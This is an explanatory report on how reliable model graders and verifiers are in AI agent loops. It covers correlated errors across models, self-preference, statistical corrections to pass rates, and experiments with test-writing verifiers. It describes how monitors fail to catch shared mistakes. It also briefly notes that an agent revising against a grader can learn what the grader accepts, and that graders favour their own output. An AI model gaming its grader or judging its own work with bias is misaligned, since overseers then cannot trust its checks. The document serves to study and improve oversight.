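A reference answer can make a grader more or less accurate. On questions with one correct answer, a reference raised J from 0.29 to 0.84, while the background knowledge raised it to 0.70. On news summaries, a grader with the original article had a J of 0.54, but adding a correct human-written summary cut it to 0.24. The grader began rejecting accurate sentences, apparently because the human summary did not mention what they said. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a similar problem with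 short answers, where a grader that relies only on references rejects correct answers that the references omit. A grader given a reference implementation of the payment fix could likewise reject a correct fix that looks quite different.

Kumar and colleagues then put the graders in a loop. A model answered, a grader reported problems, and the model revised its answer. A program, rather than the grader, scored the result. A "blind" grader was not given the material that the answer had to comply with. For comparison, the model sometimes received only an instruction to revise, and sometimes a report from a checker with information on which answers or requirements had failed.

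| Correct after one round | Following instructions | Answering questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind grader | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Instruction to revise, no report | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Grader with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Perfect report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The blind grader did the most damage in the instruction-following task, where answers had to meet requirements such as a length limit or a particular format. Its reports led the model to fix 90 unmet requirements but break 331 that it had already satisfied. The grader had wrongly flagged 185 of those 331, and the model broke the other 146 while editing something else. With no report, the model fixed 98 and broke 56.

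On a subset of 300 answers, the share of satisfied requirements fell with each round, from 85% to 73% after one, 71% after two and 68% after three.

In this test the blind grader saw only the answer, which is less than it would see in most real deployments. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran another version in which it also saw the user's request, with the specific requirements removed as if they were in a separate system prompt. The share of satisfied requirements still fell by 8 points. In the question-answering task, the blind grader saw the question and lacked only the source. Revising with its reports gave a similar result to a plain instruction to revise, so this result doesn't show that the reports did harm.

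False complaints did more harm here than random rejections did in BOBA-Bench, perhaps because the rejections gave no reason and the BOBA-Bench agents could rerun their code. A model that follows a specific but false complaint changes something that was right.

Even with the material, the main grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, barely improved the question-answering results and slightly lowered the arithmetic ones. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded with the same material, results on all three tasks improved by 6 to 16 points. When Haiku graded without it, all three fell below where they started. Neither grader is a leading model, and a stronger one would probably make fewer false complaints, but it still could not check an answer against a requirement it never received.

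A grader doesn't need every available document. In question answering with retrieved passages, a grader given only the three source sentences nearest each claim, or 11% of the source, found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, with slightly more false alarms. Requiring the grader to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint reduced false alarms per error-free answer from 3.36 to 2.88. In a separate run, giving the grader a passage from an unrelated question raised that figure to 20.9, compared with 12.4 when it had no passage.

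For the payment fix, the grader therefore needs the specification, the server change and the part of the phone app that creates identifiers. Each finding should cite the requirement and the line of code that violates it.

### Agreement with experts in health care

In specialist fields, a grader may also lack the knowledge to interpret the material it reviews. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used model graders on medical text, such as diagnoses, clinical notes and answers to patients. In the 13 studies whose agreement rates it compared, graders matched human experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%.

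Raw agreement can look better than it is. If a grader and an expert each call 90% of answers correct, they will agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An agreement rate of 91% would then give a kappa of only 0.5. Li and colleagues compared kappa across 10 studies and found that it ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. One grader agreed with clinicians 80% of the time but had a kappa of 0.59.

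Agreement was higher on narrow factual tasks than on subjective ones. It was 89% when graders checked 13,290 separate statements in hospital summaries, but 73% on the quality of mental-health counselling. Small changes to the task could also lower agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it validated medical concepts, but 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts.

The result also depends on the expert standard used. In one study, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The review also found graders that confused long-standing conditions with new diagnoses, or rewarded fluent writing that contained factual errors. Many of the 134 studies used older models such as GPT-4o, so these figures may understate what current graders can do. A hospital still has to test a grader on the task it will grade, since a good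 result on discharge summaries may not apply to counselling.

### Measuring a grader and correcting its pass rate

To measure a grader, the shop can draw a random sample of the agent's fixes from the point in the loop where the grader will run. Engineers label each fix correct or wrong without seeing the grader's verdict, and the shop then calculates what share of each group the grader accepted. The sample must contain enough wrong fixes, because the miss rate, the share of wrong fixes the grader accepted, is calculated only from those.

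The same two shares can correct the pass rate that the grader reports. A grader accepts most of the correct work and some of the wrong work, so

observed pass rate = true rate × share of correct work accepted + (1 − true rate) × share of wrong work accepted

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed pass rate − share of wrong work accepted) / (share of correct work accepted − share of wrong work accepted)

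Suppose the grader accepts 75% of the agent's fixes, and the labelled sample shows that it accepts 40% of wrong fixes and 90% of correct ones. The true rate of correct fixes is then (0.75 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40), or 70%. Out of 100 fixes, 70 would be correct, and the grader would accept 63 of them. It would also accept 12 of the 30 wrong fixes, for a total of 75.

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to compare human and AI reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. It recognised 87.1% of real matches but also reported a match for 3.2% of non-matching pairs. Even a small false-positive rate matters when real matches are rare. With these rates, an observed match rate of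 5% corresponds to a true rate of about 2%, while an observed rate of 20% barely changes.

The correction adjusts the overall rate but does not identify which fixes are wrong. In the shop's example, 12 of every 75 accepted fixes are still wrong, and the loop will build on them.

The formula divides by Youden's J, so a weak grader (one with a low J) magnifies every measurement error. With a J of 0.50, a 1-point error in the observed pass rate changes the estimate by 2 points. With a J of 0.05, which is typical of the BOBA-Bench reviewers, the same error changes it by 20 points.

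Small samples also make the corrected rate imprecise. If the shop labels 100 fixes and finds 30 wrong, of which the grader accepted 12, the true share of wrong fixes the grader accepts could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%. That uncertainty alone puts the corrected rate between 53% and 77%. Using the 100 labels without the grader gives a tighter estimate, roughly 60% to 78%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, therefore favours a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust them:

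estimate = correct share in the labelled sample + λ × (grader's pass rate on all work − its pass rate on the labelled sample)

The weight λ shrinks towards zero as the grader gets worse, so a useless grader leaves the human estimate unchanged. Suppose the engineers find 70% of the sample correct, and the grader accepts 77% of the sample but 75% of all fixes, so the sample was probably slightly easier than average. With λ at 0.56, about the best value for this grader, the estimate is 69%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the grader's two error rates to a range that the human labels support. This helped most when labels were scarce.

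### When the correction fails

The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the agent gets better or worse overall, provided the grader's two acceptance rates stay the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) states this assumption. Those rates can change with a new task or with a new proposer that makes different kinds of mistakes.

Suppose the shop switches to an agent whose fixes are correct 60% of the time. This agent's mistakes are subtler, so the grader accepts 60% of them instead of 40%, and it still accepts 90% of correct fixes. The observed pass rate is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.60, or 78%. If the shop applies its old correction, it estimates the share of correct fixes as (0.78 − 0.40) / 0.50, or 76%. It would conclude that the new agent is 6 points better than the old one, when it is actually 10 points worse.

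Fiedler found a real case of this with biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). The raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero.

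Using separate error rates for each model avoided the confident wrong answer, but the range was too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but overestimated the gap between the two at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, and weakening the conclusion if J is low or the difference is large.

Changes inside the loop can have the same effect, because a new test that catches simple slips leaves the grader with harder errors. An agent that revises its work against the grader's comments can also learn what the grader accepts. The shop therefore needs new human labels when it changes the model, task, prompt or earlier checks. It should also label some accepted work regularly, even when nothing has changed.

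## How far models make the same mistakes

A second model helps an agent loop most when it makes different mistakes from the agent. If the shop's grader would have stored payment identifiers separately for each login session, it will probably approve a fix that does the same. Several research groups have measured how often models make the same mistakes. Most used multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to tell whether two wrong answers are the same.

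### Measuring shared mistakes

Overall agreement between two models reveals little about shared mistakes, because good models agree whenever both are right.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both models got wrong. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. A higher rate suggests that something leads both models to the same mistake.

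Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use every question but subtract the agreement that chance would produce. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here κₚ is CAPA, c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement expected by chance. A model gives each option a probability, so observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from those probabilities. For one question, this is the sum over the options of p₁ × p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for that option. c_obs is the average over all questions. Chance agreement is

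c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × w

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and w is the average of 1 / (number of options − 1). The first term covers both models being right, and the second covers both being wrong and landing on the same wrong option.

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and always put all their probability on one option. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 × 1/3, or 0.653. If the models give the same answer on 75% of questions, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.28. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum.

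An older measure, error consistency, counts two models as agreeing whenever both get a question wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. With only two options, such as accept and reject, two wrong answers are always the same, and CAPA is equivalent to error consistency when each model simply picks one option.

### Shared errors across more than 350 models

Kim and colleagues analysed two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results.

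| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance rate is lower on HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options. Agreement exceeded chance for every pair of models on HuggingFace and for 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

Some pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two Llama models, one of which extends the other to handle images, did so 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A team using both as independent reviewers could not have known from the names that their errors overlapped so much.

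Models from the same developer shared more errors, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on HuggingFace. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they were unrelated. According to the regression on Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74%.

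Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. A team that replaces both its agent and its grader with stronger models will probably get fewer errors, but the two models may share more of the remaining errors.

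### How a grader comes to accept a shared mistake

The simplest way to grade an answer is to work out one's own and compare. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. The marked score then has two parts:

marked score = share where both are right + share where both give the same wrong answer

Suppose a grader marks a model's answers by comparing them with its own. Out of 100 questions, the grader gets 80 right and the model gets 60 right. Both are right on 55 and both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on 9 of those 15, the grader accepts 9 of the model's 40 wrong answers. It also rejects 5 of the model's 60 right answers, so the model scores 64% instead of 60%. If they gave the same wrong answer on only 5 of the 15, the grader would accept 5 of the 40 wrong answers.

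In the real data, too, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

A real grader also sees the other model's reasoning, which could change its verdict. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had 11 models answer questions from 21 tasks and separately judge other models' answers to the same questions. All 11 judged better on questions they had answered correctly. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89 out of 100 on those questions and 33 on the ones it had got wrong. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers that the grader accepted.

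Much of that gap comes from differences in question difficulty. Other models usually fail on the questions the grader answers incorrectly, so fewer of the answers it judges there are right. A grader that accepted everything would have an F1 of 89 if 80% of the answers were right and 33 if 20% were. When Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the judged answer was correct, the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging it correctly fell below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never reached 0.5.

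So gaps in a grader's own knowledge explain only some of its misses. The graders also accepted answers too readily, and on average the share each one accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was right. Even on MMLU-Pro questions they had answered correctly themselves, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 rejected only around 60% of another model's wrong answers.

Lin and colleagues then gave each grader its own earlier answer as a reference. On MMLU-Pro, this improved the verdicts of graders that could answer more than half of the questions. But it also makes the setup more like Kim and colleagues' simulation, where a wrong answer passes if it matches the grader's own. If the shop's grader first writes its own payment fix and makes the same mistake about login sessions as the agent, the comparison will make it more likely to approve the agent's fix.

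### Graders favour models similar to themselves

Goel and colleagues tested whether a grader's similarity to a model affects how it marks that model's answers. Nine graders, working without an answer key, marked 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. The 39 models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which gave their true accuracy and their similarity to each grader.

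Graders gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. In the multiple-choice version, however, the Llama model was more accurate, answering 51% of questions correctly compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model.

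More accurate models also tend to be more similar to a good grader, which inflates the 0.84 correlation. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, still significant for all nine graders. Goel and colleagues do not claim that similarity causes the higher scores, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities. The graders date from 2024 and are well behind current models.

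### Self-preference

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour its own output over equally good work by another model. A high win rate for the grader's own answers does not prove self-preference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a strong model may choose its own answers because they are better.

Later studies therefore counted only cases where the grader wrongly preferred its own answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that these cases are still not enough to show self-preference, because a model that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer whoever wrote it. They replaced the grader's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from a different model, and measured how much more often the grader chose its own.

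Applying this control to experiments from four earlier papers, using 16 models, left only about half of the earlier results statistically significant. On a benchmark of helpful answers, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers a 38% chance of winning on average, but only 5 points of that were extra preference for its own work, and the rest was ordinary poor grading. The extra preference was greater in larger Qwen models. It was near zero or negative for the three smaller models and rose to 9 points for the 14B model and 12 for the 32B model.

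In a more recent medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own answer higher than a panel of other models ranked the same answer. Each model also favoured answers from its own model family by about as much. Removing the rubric left the effect in place for seven of eight graders. This design keeps the answer fixed, but the panel's ranking isn't necessarily right. A model may make a medical error in its answer and then rank that answer highly because it makes the same error when grading.

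One proposed cause of self-preference is that a model recognises its own text and favours it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asked graders whether they had written each output. Self-preference was stronger for outputs they recognised as their own, most clearly on a coding benchmark. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labelling identical text as the grader's own or as another model's changed its score. However, self-preference fell by about 8% when the medical study revealed who had written each answer, although recognition should have increased it.

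Another proposed cause of self-preference is familiarity. A model's own phrasing is predictable to it, and several studies reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) link predictable text to higher scores. But the rubric study still found self-preference when it compared only the texts that were most predictable to each grader, clearly in coding and very slightly in health questions. Familiarity also cannot explain why a label changes the score of an identical text.

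Shared beliefs are a simpler explanation for part of the effect, and they fit Goel and colleagues' finding that graders also favour similar models. In an agent loop, shared beliefs matter more than whether the grader recognises the author, because hiding the author's name from the shop's grader would not help it catch a misreading of "retry" that both models share.

Current models show a similar pattern on professional work. Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In the November round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, models preferred their own output to better human work. They may simply have failed to recognize that the human work was better, which is the possibility Roytburg and colleagues' control tests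 for. Either way, a loop that used such a model to choose between the two versions would keep the worse one.

### The effective number of judges

If one grader shares some of the agent's mistakes, adding more graders and taking a vote can help. How much it helps depends on how strongly the graders' errors correlate.

Give each of k judges a 1 on every item it gets wrong and a 0 otherwise. Suppose that these error scores all have the same variance v and that every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the judges' average error score is then

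(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For n fully independent judges, it would be v / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

When the pairs have different correlations, ρ is their mean. For nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.391, the formula gives n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges brings n closer to 1/ρ, about 2.6 here, but never above it.

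| Mean correlation | 2 judges | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 2.78 | 3.46 | 5 |
| 0.391 | 1.44 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.56 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.36 | 1.47 | 1.55 | 1.67 |

A loop doesn't have to take a vote. It can instead require every judge to accept, in which case a wrong fix gets through only if all of them miss it. For two judges that each miss a share m of the wrong fixes, the share that both miss is

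m² + ρm(1 − m)

where ρ is now the correlation of their misses on wrong fixes alone. For the shop's two evaluators that each accept 10 of 40 wrong fixes, a correlation of 0.391 lets 5 or 6 past both, compared with 2 or 3 if their misses are unrelated. The second judge is still useful, but it lets through about twice as many errors as the shop would expect from independent judges, and requiring both approvals also produces more false alarms.

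### Nine judges, two effective votes

The figure of 0.391 comes from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three language datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses was the better explanation. A hundred people had labelled each of these items, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two responses.

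Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority vote would be if the judges kept their individual error rates but made their errors independently.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

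The panel matched its best member on MNLI and did worse than that on the other three. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Unanimous votes were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if errors were independent. Treating a unanimous vote as near-certain would therefore be badly overconfident.

Some items are hard for everyone, so judges with nothing else in common can still make errors on the same items. To test how much this matters, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. The mean correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty for people explains little of the original correlation. Some items could still be hard for models even though people agree on them.

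Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. The correlation between judges' errors was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. Rewording the prompt or raising the sampling temperature changed almost nothing. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the errors more alike and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

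The best single judge has an advantage in this comparison because Kohli identified it from the same labels used to score it. The best judge was also a different model on MNLI (Qwen3-32B) than on SNLI (Claude Sonnet 4.5). A team without labelled fixes would not know which judge to trust, and a panel at least protects it from choosing the worst one.

This also explains why an earlier study by Verga and colleagues favoured panels. According to Kohli, that study found that panels of smaller, diverse models beat single large judges on six datasets, but it compared the panels with the average judge, and a panel can easily beat its average member even when it does worse than its best one.

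### Counting the votes differently

A majority vote gives every judge equal weight, so Kohli tested alternatives. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes without knowing the right answers, scored 1.3 points lower than the majority vote on MNLI and 0.8 higher on AlphaNLI. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items gained at most 0.2 points on any dataset. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the actual vote and one in which judges' errors were independent. A third method, which gives less weight to judges whose errors correlate, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI.

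Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent opinion from such a panel is too broad. The effective number describes the result of averaging votes, but votes also contain other information. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use the pattern of agreement as evidence.

Suppose the shop has three judges, and the second and third tend to agree on wrong fixes but disagree on correct ones. The first judge rejects a fix and the other two accept it. A majority vote accepts the fix, although agreement between those two judges is more typical of a wrong one. An Ising model, which physicists first used to describe magnets, captures such patterns:

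P(votes | truth) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢJᵢ + Σ WᵢⱼJᵢJⱼ)

Here Jᵢ is judge i's vote, hᵢ is the judge's general leaning, and Wᵢⱼ measures how strongly judges i and j tend to vote together. The h and W values can differ between correct and incorrect work. If every W is zero, the judges' votes are independent given whether the work is correct, and the best rule is a weighted vote. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in some cases each judge alone does no better than a coin toss, but the pattern of votes across a large enough panel can be used to tell almost perfectly whether the work is correct.

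On real judges, the method was more accurate than a weighted vote that assumes the judges make errors independently. Accuracy rose from 82.0% to 91.2% in rating search results, from 69.4% to 79.2% in detecting toxic text and from 73.7% to about 80% in judging summaries. The algorithm estimates the model without labels by alternating between guessing the right answers and refitting the judges' tendencies, but it needs many items to do so.

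These gains do not directly contradict Kohli's negative result, since the tasks, judges and methods all differ. Balasubramanian and colleagues don't report how well the best single judge did, so their panel might still lose to it. Kohli cites a related method that cut errors in combining votes by up to 25%, but did not test it on the nine judges. If all the judges accept a wrong fix for the same reason they accept correct ones, their votes look the same in both cases, so no counting rule can distinguish the wrong fix from the correct ones.

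### A different kind of judge with the same errors

All nine of Kohli's judges are chat models. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether a judge with a different design makes different mistakes. A decision model returns only a probability for each permitted answer, with no written reasoning. They tested two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, alongside fast, cheap chat models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All the models applied the same criteria to 5,003 human-labelled judgments from seven benchmarks, including essays, dialogues and chemistry answers.

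The decision models were often about as accurate as the chat models, which cost 16 to 357 times as much. But the two kinds of judge tended to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 84 errors on graded scales about which Jev was most confident, 12 from each of seven datasets, and looked up the three chat models' verdicts on the same items. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each chat model gave that answer on other items with the same criterion and the same human label. The chat models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

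More expensive chat models from the same vendors did little better, repeating 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's. The median verdict of several judges did not significantly beat the most accurate single judge. Overlapping errors also limit the benefit of escalating doubtful cases from a cheap judge to a stronger one.

Similar training may explain some of this. The Decider builds on a Qwen language model, and its developers labeled some of its training data with an OpenAI model closely related to one of the three chat judges. TypeSafe does not disclose what it trained Jev on. Only two decision models were tested, so the result may not hold for others. It does show that a different output format and vendor are poor evidence that a model will make different errors.

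### Wrong answer keys

All these studies count an answer as an error if it differs from an answer key or a human label. If the key or label is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share a mistake.

A few errors in a test's answer key can make accurate models appear to share many more mistakes than they do. Suppose that 30 of a test's 1,000 four-option questions have the wrong answer in the key, and that two models make unrelated errors. If each model knows 95% of the answers and picks at random among the wrong options on the rest, they will give the same answer on about 89% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each knows only 60%, the figure is about 36%. Kim and colleagues found high agreement that rose with accuracy, and errors in the key could produce that pattern on their own. Their figures are therefore best read as an upper estimate of how often strong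 models share real mistakes.

Ambiguous items cause a similar problem. In the decision-model study, 72 of Jev's most confident errors were on items that several people had rated, and the raters had disagreed on 62 of these. On such items, the judges may have agreed on a reasonable answer that most raters did not choose.

Kohli's data suggest that ambiguity isn't the whole explanation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the nine judges still amounted to only 2.67 effective ones. Kohli's estimate for human panels on the same datasets was 4.0 to 5.8, about twice the models' figure. That estimate treats people as interchangeable, so it leaves out any habits that particular people share and probably overstates the independence of human panels.

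### From multiple choice to agent work

A payment fix can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so two agents may both fail the task with different bugs, and each might notice the other's. Kohli warns that correlations could differ in code review, and Goel and colleagues kept to multiple choice because they had no reliable way to measure the similarity of free text.

Evidence from agent work is less direct, but it also suggests that models' failures overlap. On 90 of the 280 chains in BOBA-Bench, the ten models either all succeeded or all failed on their first attempt. If their failures were unrelated, we would expect this on fewer than one chain. Uneven difficulty and flawed hidden tests explain some of this agreement, and models that fail the same chain may have made different mistakes. Iyengar's finding that some wrong answers in mathematics pass most graders is more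 relevant to agent loops, because it concerns what graders accept.

The shop can measure the overlap on its own work by running each candidate grader on the same labelled fixes. A second grader adds little if it accepts nearly all the wrong fixes that the first one accepts, even when its name or design is very different.

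## Fresh context or a different model

The shop can separate the reviewer from the agent by running the same model in a fresh context or by using a different model. In a fresh context, the reviewer doesn't see the conversation that led to the fix. A different model may lack some of the assumptions that the agent's model learned in training.

Two experiments from October 2026 compared a fresh context with a different model. In one, another company's model added nothing, while in the other, a model from another company found errors that the agent's own model missed. Much of this difference probably comes from how capable each outside model was, but neither experiment could separate the effect of a model's capability from the effect of using a different model.

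### Self-review in the same conversation

When a model reviews its own work in the same conversation, the review has neither a fresh context nor a different model. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had reported gains, but their loops used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so they never changed an answer that was already right. With stopping decided this way, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%.

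Later work found that models correct a mistake less often when it appears in their own output. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own answer. On average, fourteen open models without reasoning training were 64.5% less likely to get the right result when the mistake was in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the gap, so the models had the knowledge to correct it but did not use it. Reasoning models are trained on many such self-corrections, so current models probably have a smaller gap.

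*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) also found, in small samples, that presenting a claim as someone else's helped more than telling the model to distrust itself. Both results favour a fresh context, but Tsui's main test used planted mistakes. Models caught only 4% to 11% of the mistakes they had made themselves and left uncorrected, even when Tsui presented those mistakes as someone else's.

Noticing a mistake does not guarantee fixing it either. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones on an objective test, yet their accuracy barely changed. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that when a model correctly flagged an error, its replacement answer was usually wrong too. A coding agent that reruns its program gets the kind of outside feedback that Huang and colleagues excluded.

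### Forty-six planted faults

Sion and April registered their main hypotheses before running their experiment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small Python services, each from a specification, and its own tests for them. Verifiers then wrote separate tests, and Sion and April measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests detected. Each fault was a small edit to a correct program, and the basic tests supplied with the task did not catch it. Sion and April wrote 14 of the faults, and models from Mistral and Qwen wrote the other 32.

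Each verifier worked in two phases. In the first, it wrote tests from the specification and froze them before seeing the code. In the second, it could read the code and add more tests. It also received up to six deliberately altered copies of the program that its tests had failed to catch, so it could write tests for those too.

The table shows the share of faults detected, averaged over five runs.

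| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh context, first phase only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Same model, fresh context, second phase only | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Same model, fresh context, both phases | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
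| GPT-5.5, both phases | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

Two of the faults resembled the shop's second payment bug because they tied an identifier or a page marker to the login session instead of the user. The agent's own tests missed both faults in all five runs. The two-phase verifier using the same model caught them 6 times out of 10.

Overall, this verifier did better than the agent's own tests on 11 faults, worse on 1 and equally well on 34. Counting each fault once per run, the first phase's tests made 27 detections that the second phase's tests missed, and the second phase's tests made 7 that the first phase's tests missed.

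The 10-point gain does not all come from the fresh context. The verifier's only task was testing, and it also received the altered programs and used about 126,000 more tokens (the units of text a model processes). A fair test of the fresh context alone would give the agent the same task and token budget in its original conversation.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 has a similar problem. The same-model verifier did better on 13 faults and worse on none, but GPT-5.5 may have found fewer because it was less able at this task or did less work (it used only about 70,000 tokens). The experiment tested only one model from each provider, so it cannot separate these explanations from an effect of the provider. The agent's final programs were also correct in all 15 runs, so there was no shared misreading for a different model to catch.

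### False alarms and a broken test harness

Every final program was correct, so any release the tests blocked was a false alarm. The two-phase Claude verifier's tests blocked 14 of the 15 programs, GPT-5.5's tests blocked 4, and the agent's own tests blocked none.

Most of these blocks came from a defect in the test runner, which called every test without arguments. Any test that took a list of inputs therefore crashed, even on the reference program. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid. In one run, the agent correctly identified the cause and did not change its code.

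After Sion and April reran the tests properly, the Claude verifier detected 96% of the faults but blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs. A loop that required its tests to pass would have held up those eight programs. GPT-5.5 detected 87% of the faults and blocked no correct programs, which makes it look better than the original scores suggested.

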